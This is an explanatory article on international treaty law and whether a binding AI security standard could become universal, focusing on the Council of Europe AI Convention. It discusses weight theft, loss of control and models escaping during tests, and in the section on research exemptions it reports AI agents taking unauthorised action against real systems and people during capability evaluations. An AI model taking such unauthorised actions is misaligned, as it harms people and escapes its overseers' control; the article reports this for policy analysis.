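# Can an AI safety treaty become a universal security standard?

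## What would count as a universal security standard for AI

In international law, a security standard for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a rule between states that sets a level of protection against severe harm. Such harms include a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen, operators losing control of a system, and someone stealing a powerful model to misuse it. The standard would be universal if nearly all states accepted it, including the few whose companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No such standard existed in December 2026.

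Several partial standards for AI exist. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 193 countries have accepted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. The European Union's AI Act is binding and also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI (the AI Convention) for signature in September 2024. Rules that began in one region or group of states have sometimes spread to the whole world, and a rule on AI might do the same. Judging its chances first requires some knowledge of the law, because a state can be involved with a treaty in several ways that sound alike but oblige it to do very different things.

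### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of the rules for treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title.

Delegates first negotiate a text and adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. By default, all the states drafting the text must agree to it, but at an international conference two thirds of those voting are enough. A conference on AI could therefore adopt a strict text over the objections of the states with the leading developers, and those states could then decline to sign it.

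The next step is signature, which a treaty can make binding by itself. Large treaties usually also require ratification, the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. In those treaties, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the official records of several nuclear treaties. A government usually ratifies by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records, after getting any approval its constitution requires. Ratification may take years after a state signs, or never happen.

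Even then the treaty may not be in force. Treaties normally set a condition for entry into force, most often a minimum number of ratifications, and if the text is silent, every negotiating state has to consent first. A low minimum lets the treaty enter into force early with few members, while a list of named states that must all ratify gives each of them a veto. The Vienna Convention itself opened for signature in May 1969, entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties.

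A state that missed the signing can still join by accession if the treaty allows it or all the parties agree. Accession is a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Once a state has consented and the treaty is in force for it, it is a party. It must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so, though many treaties let a party withdraw on notice. A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies some provision for that state alone. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose, so a treaty can have many parties that have not all accepted the same obligations.

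### What signatories and outsiders owe

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of that treaty. This is the state's only duty, and it ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

Suppose a treaty required each party to admit inspectors to the data centres where companies train frontier models. A state that had signed but not ratified would not have to admit inspectors, report training runs or meet the treaty's security level. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties might still bar it from, say, destroying records that inspectors would later need, but it could end that obligation by announcing that it no longer intended to ratify.

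Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it assents to a right.

Parties to a treaty can bind each other in how they treat outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, contains extensive commitments of this kind. Its parties would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by any means. Only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they would deny non-parties access to such equipment. They would also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to "dissuade and prevent" development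 in non-party states. Refusing to sell chips is compatible with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, since the duty to refuse falls on the parties. But an outsider has not agreed to the treaty, so anyone who wanted to use force against its data centres would need another legal basis.

### When a treaty rule binds everyone

Customary international law is one large exception to Article 34. It consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law.

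The leading test comes from *North Sea Continental Shelf*, a 1969 ruling on a seabed dispute by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea continental shelf with West Germany by equidistance, which draws a line whose every point is equally far from the two coasts. Because the German coast bends inward, that method left West Germany a small share. Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf included the method, but West Germany had signed the convention without ratifying it. The court rejected its neighbours' argument that the method had become customary international law and bound West Germany anyway.

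The Court asked whether the rule had a "fundamentally norm-creating character", that is, whether it could serve as general law. It had doubts because Article 6 required states to seek agreement before turning to equidistance, made an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning was still disputed, and allowed reservations. The Court accepted that very widespread and representative participation might be enough on its own, provided it included the states whose interests were specially affected, but it found the number of ratifications "though respectable, hardly sufficient".

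The remaining argument rested on the practice of states, which had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and show a belief in a legal duty (*opinio juris*). Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries. Over half the states concerned were or soon became parties to the Geneva Convention, so they were presumably applying it. The Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the others believed the law required them to draw their boundaries as they did. Regular practice does not create law when states follow it only out of courtesy or convenience.

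The Court held that a short period need not prevent a new custom from forming, so time alone was not the obstacle. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on the subject, restated the law in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). It agreed that no fixed duration is necessary but added that some time must pass, so there is no "instant custom".

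An AI treaty would struggle with nearly all of this. A broad duty to prevent severe harm might have the norm-creating character that the Court wanted. A list of security controls that experts revise every year probably would not. The specially affected states are a harder problem. The International Law Commission explains the term by example: nobody could identify a customary rule on navigation without looking at what coastal states and flag states do. It warns that the term does not mean powerful states. For frontier AI, though, the states that host the developers are plainly among those most involved in the activity, and it is difficult to see a custom forming against their practice. (States that are heavily exposed to the harm may have a claim to be specially affected too.)

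When parties to a treaty follow its rules, their conduct shows little about customary international law, because the treaty already explains it. The main evidence is the behaviour of states outside the treaty, but as more states join, there are fewer outsiders to observe.

A state can also exempt itself from a customary rule if it objects clearly and publicly while the rule is forming, and keeps objecting. If a significant number of states object, no rule forms. In 1996 the ICJ found that a customary ban on the use of nuclear weapons as such had not emerged, in part because of what it called "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". A military or economic competitor that regards frontier AI as indispensable could hinder a customary rule on AI in much the same way.

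In July 2025, however, the ICJ advised unanimously that customary law obliges states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and to cooperate in doing so. Markus Gehring stresses in *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that these duties apply to states outside the climate treaties. A non-party may meet them by cooperating in a way equivalent to a party; otherwise, it must show that its policies conform to customary law. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) connects the finding to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

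This carries over to AI only partly, because the Court was applying a duty to prevent environmental harm that its earlier decisions had already recognised, and it relied on the finding that the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". No court has yet recognised such a duty for AI or found that its risks are indisputably established. The nearest candidate for such a duty is the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger does not excuse inaction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, finds support for applying the principle beyond the environment. Its notes also cite opposing views, including that of a World Trade Organization panel, which observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. Even on the optimistic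 view, custom would create only a general duty of care over AI, and states would still have to agree on how much care is enough.

### Treaties, declarations and technical standards

Governments can also make non-binding agreements, and a document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to signal aspirations, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty.

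Whether a text is legally binding depends on the intention of the states involved. The International Law Commission is now drafting guidance on how to identify that intention. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reported for the Commission's drafting committee that an express clause saying that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient". Such a clause may not be enough if the rest of the text contradicts it. Without one, states and courts have to weigh the whole document and its circumstances case by case.

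Political declarations still commit governments politically, and they can contribute to customary law. A resolution cannot create customary law by itself, but it can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. Votes against it and abstentions count as contrary evidence.

A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body, and it is voluntary until a law or a contract requires it. For example, states might affirm in a declaration that developers should protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A treaty might oblige each party to make its developers protect the weights. A technical standard would specify who may open the files, how the company encrypts them and how often someone tests the defences. A workable security standard for AI probably needs both a treaty and a technical standard,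 because the treaty creates the obligation and the technical standard defines it precisely enough to measure compliance.

### Three senses of "security"

People who call for AI security often mean different things by it. It can mean protecting people from criminals who misuse AI or from AI systems that escape their operators' control. It can also mean protecting AI systems from attackers who want to tamper with them or steal their weights. The third meaning is national security, a state's protection of its own territory, secrets and power.

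A security standard for AI has to cover both harm from AI and theft of AI, since a company's safeguards against misuse do little good once a thief can run the model without them. National security is harder to reconcile with these two aims. It gives governments a strong motive to prevent theft, but an equally strong one to keep foreign inspectors out of the places where theft or loss of control might occur. It may also lead a government to build the capabilities that a standard would restrain. A government that announces an agreement on "AI security" could mean any of the three, so it helps to find out which.

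### Four tests

Any proposed instrument can then face four questions:

- Coverage: whom does it bind? The number of states matters less than whether they include the ones whose conduct creates the risk.
- Content: does it state a level of safety? A rough check is whether two competent inspectors, looking at the same laboratory, would agree on whether it complied.
- Force: does it bind under international law? The instrument must be a treaty or have become custom. A treaty must also be in force for the state in question, without a reservation that guts it.
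- Checking: would anyone find a breach, and what would happen next?

A binding treaty can still fail the content test if it sets no level of security for the systems at issue. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the AI Convention as the only binding international treaty on AI, but concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed it took on no obligation directed at general-purpose AI models by doing so.

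In the first of two hypothetical instruments, 190 states declare that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, without specifying a required level. Its coverage looks nearly perfect, but a declaration of this kind binds none of them. It also fails on content. Nobody can check compliance, because no conduct would count as a breach. The declaration is unlikely to become binding through customary international law, because states cannot develop a uniform practice around a rule that specifies no conduct. UNESCO's recommendation is the closest real example in membership and legal force, though it contains far more guidance.

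In the second, 20 states conclude a treaty. Each promises that no company on its territory will train a model above a stated capability unless the company's defences can withstand a stated class of attacker and independent testers have found that the model gives no substantial help with biological weapons. Inspectors may visit at short notice, and a party that blocks them loses access to the other parties' chips. Once in force, this treaty meets the criteria for content, force and checking.

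The coverage of a 20-state treaty depends on which states join. If they include every state that hosts a frontier developer, the treaty covers most of the present danger with about a tenth of the world's governments, but it will cover less as developers elsewhere catch up or existing ones move abroad. If the leading states stay out, inspectors may find full compliance only among countries that were never going to build a frontier model. The number of signatures can hide this problem, because a state can sign without ratifying. Suppose the treaty needs 15 ratifications and all 20 states sign, but the only two with frontier developers never ratify. The treaty still enters into force once 15 of the others ratify, while those two have only the limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties not to defeat its object and purpose.

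## The Council of Europe's AI treaty: what it requires and whom it binds

The AI Convention is the only binding treaty on AI, so it is the natural place to look for the beginnings of a universal standard. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe, including the United States, helped write it, and its preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework". However, most of the treaty protects rights that people already have, and very little of it concerns the security of powerful models. It had not entered into force by early December 2026.

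The member governments chose this focus before the negotiations began. Through the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, they asked for a text based on its human rights standards and "conducive to innovation", according to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024). A drafting committee negotiated the text from June 2022 to March 2024. Besides the 46 member states and the European Union, eleven states took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. None of the eleven came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, so China and India took no part in drafting the treaty.

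### What the treaty requires of governments

Under Article 1, activities throughout the life of an AI system must be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Each party has to "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve this and match them to the severity and probability of harm. Because "maintain" is enough, a state whose laws already do the job can join without changing them. Existing legislation may be just as sufficient as new legislation, in the Council of Europe's account, and a party may also use non-binding guidance or agreements with industry. The drafters did not intend to create any new human rights obligations. (Their Explanatory Report is a help in reading the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.)

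Under the general duties in Articles 4 and 5, each party must keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations and protect elections, courts and public debate. Articles 7 to 13 add seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most are a sentence or two long. The drafters kept them general so that governments could apply them in fast-changing circumstances.

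Article 12, on reliability, is the only principle that mentions the security of AI systems. It obliges each party to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability and trust, and adds that these "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security. A government could therefore claim to comply without imposing any security requirements on developers.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who receives a benefit and rejects someone's claim, Article 14 requires the state to ensure that the system is documented, that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that there is an authority to complain to. These duties apply only to the extent that the state's other international obligations require a remedy. Under Article 15, people whose rights a system significantly affects must have effective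 procedural safeguards, and the state should try to ensure that they know when they are dealing with an AI system. A judge or an ombudsman could apply these rules. Most of the applications that the drafters list as possible sources of harm also involve decisions about individuals, such as credit decisions, recruitment, policing and border control.

Article 16 comes closest to safety regulation. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures have to:

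- take account of how a system will be used, and of how severe and how likely its effects are
- continue throughout the system's life, with monitoring and written records
- require testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate".

Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with those values.

Article 16 arguably already covers catastrophes. An engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, parties have to weigh severity, and the preamble encourages them to consider wider risks, including those to human health. But each party decides which tests are appropriate, what they should look for and which results should keep a system off the market, so two parties could apply Article 16 in good faith to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

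Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties to discuss problems, exchange information, recommend how to interpret the text and consider additions to it. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public bodies and private companies. Other supervision is domestic, done by one or more independent bodies that each party sets up or designates. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The treaty provides for no international inspectors, court or penalties, and a party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

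### The choice over private companies

Private companies build most frontier AI, so much of the treaty's effect depends on how far it covers them. Article 3(1)(a) obliges each party to apply the AI Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For companies' other AI activities, Article 3(1)(b) obliges each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's aim. A party can do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the duties described above, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change its declaration later.

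The second option is very loose. The Council of Europe stresses that the obligation is binding and that acknowledging the risks is not enough, but it accepts that a party may need no new legislation and can rely on voluntary measures. A government could arguably meet its obligation by collecting safety pledges from its AI developers. The drafters expected the approach of such parties to develop over time, but the treaty sets no deadline.

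Only three signatories had made a declaration about private companies by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an official record of treaty actions. Their texts differ a good deal:

| Signatory | Date | What it will do about private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors |
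| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI, through its AI Act and other EU law, to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU |

Norway's promise is the broadest because it isn't limited to a particular market or law. The EU has accepted the same chapters, but its declaration, as worded, might not cover a company that developed a system in Europe purely for export. The EU also plans no new rules. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), it will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. (The Council of the European Union, in which EU governments vote on legislation, is separate from the Council of Europe.) Ukraine's declaration contains almost nothing an outsider could check. The remaining 18 signatories,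 including the United States and Britain, can still make their choice when they ratify.

Article 3(1)(b) of the AI Convention gives governments much of the freedom over private-sector AI that a reservation would have given them, and that is where uniform rules would matter most for frontier AI. The treaty may still look stricter than many others because Article 34 bans all reservations except one for federal states.

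Switzerland's plans illustrate how a government might use the treaty's flexibility. The country decided in February 2025 to ratify it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), describes a forthcoming law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government is also preparing non-binding measures. One of these, a guide that helps companies and trade associations write voluntary codes of conduct, is already complete. It includes ready-made passages at three levels of detail.

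Some supporters of the treaty have criticized this looseness. Before ministers adopted the text, Ævarsdóttir examined the draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, and her committee proposed improvements after considering stakeholders' objections. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for states to ratify the treaty, has pressed them to commit to covering the private sector in full. The news outlet Swissinfo describes the treaty as aimed more at public sector projects and as leaving each state wide discretion in how it carries out its duties.

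The legal scholar Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. As a human rights organisation, the Council starts from what states owe to people. Duties on companies arise indirectly, through a state's duty to protect people from others, and states have long disagreed about how far that duty extends.

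Defenders regard the flexibility as an advantage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) presents the treaty as a common minimum that leaves parties free to protect people better, and argues that the treaty can reach countries where the AI Act does not apply. The Council of Europe adds that the parties' legal systems are too diverse for a single method. These arguments are reasonable for a human rights treaty, because a minimum in many countries is worth having even if some do more. They are weaker for the security of frontier models, because an attacker who wants to steal or misuse one can target the least protected developer.

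### National security, defence and unreleased models

Article 3 also limits the treaty's subject matter, and it treats national security, defence and research differently.

A party need not apply the AI Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The exemption covers contractors as well as government agencies. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the treaty still applies to the civilian ones.

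The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters did not have to negotiate the wording of this exclusion because they took it from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from all of the organisation's work.

The treaty's research exemption covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Researchers must still follow existing law and professional standards. The drafters expected a system to comply with the treaty in principle once its developer makes it available, including in how it was designed and built.

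These limits cause few problems for the welfare claimant, but they exclude much of what a security standard would need to cover. After a company has trained a powerful model but before it releases it, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could escape the company's control during a test. The research exemption appears to leave the model outside the treaty during this period. A party that wanted to regulate the model could argue that it is already "available for use" because the company's own staff use it, but the treaty does not define that phrase.

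It could also argue that testing itself endangers people, which would bring the tests back within the treaty. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

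Despite the research exemption, Article 25 obliges parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research. Governments could use the Conference of the Parties to report incidents of the kind the institute described, but they are unlikely to discuss national security there. The Council of the European Union has told the European Commission, which will speak for the EU at the Conference, not to discuss AI activities related to national security.

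### Who has signed, and whom the treaty binds

In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Ten signed on the first day, and the other eleven followed over the next 21 months, ending with Albania in June 2026.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The last signatory is the EU. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text had not signed it. States that took no part in the drafting, such as China, need an invitation to join.

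The treaty's one ratification came from the EU. The European Parliament approved the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU completed the process on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). There was no sign of a second ratification by early December.

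The treaty has only one ratification, too few to enter into force, so legally it has no parties. Some accounts suggest otherwise. The Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025) announced that Ukraine "has joined", although the article also explains that parliament still had to ratify. Even the Dutch database lists all 21 signatories in a column headed "Party". For now, the 20 states that have signed but not ratified have only a signatory's limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The EU has ratified but is in much the same position until others do, though EU law imposes the AI Act's requirements regardless of the treaty.

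### When the treaty could enter into force

Under Article 30, the treaty can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If all four had arrived on 15 December 2026, the three months would have ended on 15 March 2027 and the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April. If the last of them arrived on 10 June 2027, it would enter into force on 1 October.

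The three ratifications required from Council of Europe members are harder to get than the organisation's size suggests, because 27 of its 46 members are also in the EU and, under EU law, cannot ratify on their own for now. The Council of the European Union reasoned that the treaty overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that only the EU has the power to conclude it, and "only the Union should become a party". France and Germany, for example, will be subject to the treaty through the EU, but neither can supply one of the three ratifications.

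The decision leaves one way for EU members to join the treaty themselves. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the members receive permission to join alongside it. This fallback cannot help the treaty enter into force, because the Conference will adopt its voting rules only in the twelve months after that happens. Other parties could also find the EU's demand hard to accept. With the minimum of five parties and one vote for each of the other four, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. Any party could refuse, because the Conference has to adopt its rules by consensus.

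The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. The fourth ratification could come from another of the 19 or from a signatory outside Europe, such as Japan or Canada.

The target of three of fifteen is low, and the treaty may well reach it, but at least one willing state, Switzerland, is moving slowly. When it announced its plan to ratify, Swissinfo reported that parliament would receive the necessary changes to the law by the end of 2026. In October 2026, Switzerland's OFCOM said the public consultation on the draft law would take place in spring 2027, and parliament will need time after that.

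### How the treaty does on the four tests

The treaty's coverage depends largely on who joins after the EU. It could enter into force with only the EU, Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Switzerland as parties. It would then apply across 31 European countries but not in the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. The mapping study of twenty jurisdictions treats a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold it takes from Californian law. Outside estimates put Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, below that threshold. By this measure, none of the five parties would host a frontier developer, although the EU could still regulate foreign companies that sell there.

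The treaty fails the content test because it specifies no level of security that an inspector could check. None of its articles mentions general-purpose AI, dangerous capabilities or the protection of model weights.

A treaty that leaves the details to its parties could still work well if their own laws were strong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives the best evidence on whether they are. It covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still influence how others use and regulate AI, from the EU to Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. It reviews laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals in force or under discussion by the end of July 2026, and records individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It also records where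 a provision was confirmed to be missing.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and about three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions addressed a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Most bodies that evaluate AI had no power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, the researchers found no jurisdiction that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

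These figures do not cover the United States or China, and the sample is not a list of the treaty's signatories. But they show how little a promise to "adopt or maintain" measures may add. Where national law places no duties on model developers, a government could keep its existing rules and declare that it was taking "other appropriate measures". The EU is the main exception, but the duties there come from the AI Act, which would apply even without the treaty.

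The treaty is a binding agreement, but it does not yet have enough ratifications to enter into force. Once in force, it would place real duties on its parties, especially over their own use of AI.

Checking compliance would depend largely on governments' own reports. The Conference could compare these reports and question a party about gaps, and an independent national body might find problems in its own country. But if a government submitted a misleading report, the treaty would give the other parties no right to inspect a laboratory and no agreed penalty to impose.

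### Whether it can grow by protocol

Supporters of the treaty can reasonably answer the complaint about content by pointing out that it is a framework convention, which sets general duties first and leaves room for detailed agreements later. The preamble provides for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the Conference's tasks include considering additions. The Council of Europe acknowledges that AI will bring challenges that nobody could foresee when the treaty was drafted. States could therefore negotiate a protocol (a further treaty attached to the first) on the security of frontier models. They would start with an existing membership, regular meetings, a secretariat and a shared definition of AI.

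A protocol would also be easier to bring into force than an amendment to the treaty. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it, so a single party could block it. States could write a protocol that took effect among those that ratified it. But joining the AI Convention would not commit a state to the protocol, so a government could accept the Convention's general duties without the protocol's detailed ones and still describe itself as a party to the treaty.

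The negotiators of a security protocol would have to reopen the limits in Article 3. Since a new treaty can have a different scope, they could cover unreleased models and drop the choice that Article 3 gives parties over private companies. The EU would have to work out again who should join. Its decision on the AI Convention leaves the division of powers between the EU and its members open for future agreements, and recognises that national security is each member state's sole responsibility. If a protocol touched on national security, EU members might therefore have to ratify it individually, as well as the EU.

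The exclusion of defence is harder to change because it comes from the Statute of the Council of Europe, not the AI Convention. A protocol to the Convention could require a company to protect a commercial model from theft, but governments that wanted common rules for military models would have to negotiate them elsewhere.

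## Opening a regional treaty to the rest of the world

The simplest way to make a regional treaty universal is to leave its text alone and let more states join. The existing parties avoid a new negotiation in which they might lose provisions they value. The drawback is that newcomers have to accept rules they did not help write. Governments have often tried this, with very uneven results, as four treaties from Europe or the rich countries illustrate (the figures for the Water Convention are from mid-2025):

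| Treaty | Subject | Open to outsiders since | Parties | Parties from outside the original group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 (1981) | Personal data | 1985 | 55 | 8 (15 percent) |
| Tax convention (1988) | Help between tax authorities | 2011 | About 130 states | More than half |
| Water Convention (1992) | Shared rivers and lakes | 2016 | More than 50 | About 15 (over a quarter) |
| Oviedo Convention (1997) | Biology and medicine | 1999 | 31 | None |

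### Convention 108 and its unfinished update

Convention 108 is the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data. Each party must have a law that makes organisations collect data fairly and for specified purposes, keep it secure, and let people see and correct their own records. The treaty opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in October 1985. From then on, the Committee of Ministers could invite any state in the world to join.

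Uruguay became the first country from outside Europe to join in 2013, more than 27 years later. Senegal, Mauritius and Tunisia followed, and Cape Verde became the fifth in June 2018, according to DataGuidance's *International*, a legal news service. Mexico joined the same year, and Argentina and Morocco had joined by the end of May 2019. No other state has joined since. The 55 parties are these eight, the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and Russia, which stayed in the treaty after the Council excluded it in 2022.

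The accession procedure was not the main obstacle. The Council of Europe's *Parties*, a page on the treaty's membership, lists its expert committee's opinions on nine accession requests from outside states between 2011 and 2017. Eight of those states joined, usually within about two years of the opinion, although Morocco took seven. The ninth, Burkina Faso, had an invitation by 2018 but did not join.

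Few countries applied to join the treaty. Well over a hundred have data protection laws, so many more could have applied, but they had little to gain. The main benefit available to a country in this field is an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there freely. Under EU law, the European Commission should take accession to Convention 108 into account, but a country can get the decision without it. Argentina got one in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012, both before they acceded.

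Data protection rules spread around the world mostly by means other than a treaty. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) attributes the wide acceptance of the EU's data protection law as a model to the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. A government could copy the rules it liked without binding itself to other countries.

Even the treaty's founders have been slow to ratify its update. The Council of Europe opened the revised version, often called Convention 108+, in October 2018. Its additions include a duty to report data breaches and new rights for people affected by algorithmic decisions. It could enter into force once every party to the original had ratified it or, after five years, with 38 ratifications.

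Portugal's ratification in October 2023 was the 29th, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ratified Council of Europe Convention No. 108 on Data Protection*. Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, a page of the Dutch treaty database, lists two more ratifications that autumn, followed by Greece and Monaco in March 2025. Moldova ratified in May 2026, according to Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). After more than seven years, the total was 34, still four short of the 38 required. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden had signed on the first day but had not ratified. Of the eight parties from outside Europe, only Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay had ratified.

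A treaty becomes harder to revise as it adds parties, because a larger group must ratify each new version. An eight-year delay is workable for data protection, but a security level written for frontier models in 2018 would have been useless by 2026.

### Why the tax convention grew so fast

The Council of Europe wrote the tax convention with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The convention lets one country's tax authority ask another's for information about a taxpayer or for help collecting a debt. It opened in January 1988 and entered into force in April 1995. Only members of the two organisations could join, and by early 2010 only about fifteen had.

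The financial crisis then made fighting tax evasion urgent for large governments. In April 2009 leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, declared that the era of banking secrecy was over and threatened sanctions against tax havens. They also wanted developing countries to benefit from the new openness.

In May 2010 the parties adopted a protocol that let any state ask to join and updated the convention's rules. The original convention predated the agreed international standard on exchanging information, according to the preamble in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake wederzijdse administratieve bijstand in belastingzaken*, the official Dutch publication of the text. Under that standard, a state cannot refuse a request merely because a bank holds the information.

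The protocol needed only five ratifications and entered into force in June 2011, about a year after its adoption. At first it applied only to the parties that had ratified it, so slower parties could not hold up the rest.

About 150 jurisdictions now take part. Seventeen are territories such as the Cayman Islands, to which a state has extended the treaty, and a few others have signed but not ratified it. More than half of the roughly 130 states belong to neither the Council of Europe nor the OECD. States are still joining. Fiji signed on 15 January 2026 and ratified eleven days later, according to the Council of Europe's *Latest Conventions*.

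Many of the newcomers had little interest in the Council of Europe's other treaties. In the Council of Europe's (2021) list of outsiders' participation, Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain and Barbados had each joined only the tax convention.

States that could have joined before the treaty was opened offer a rough test of how much of this growth came from opening it. Australia, Austria and Canada were OECD members in 1988, so the 2010 protocol did not make them eligible. Yet Australia signed only in November 2011, during a G20 summit, and Austria in May 2013, according to Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*. The convention did not enter into force for Canada until March 2014, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2014). Something other than the opening must have led them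 to join. The better text may have attracted Australia, but it is a less likely explanation for Austria, which had long defended its banking secrecy and had to do more under the new rules than under the old ones.

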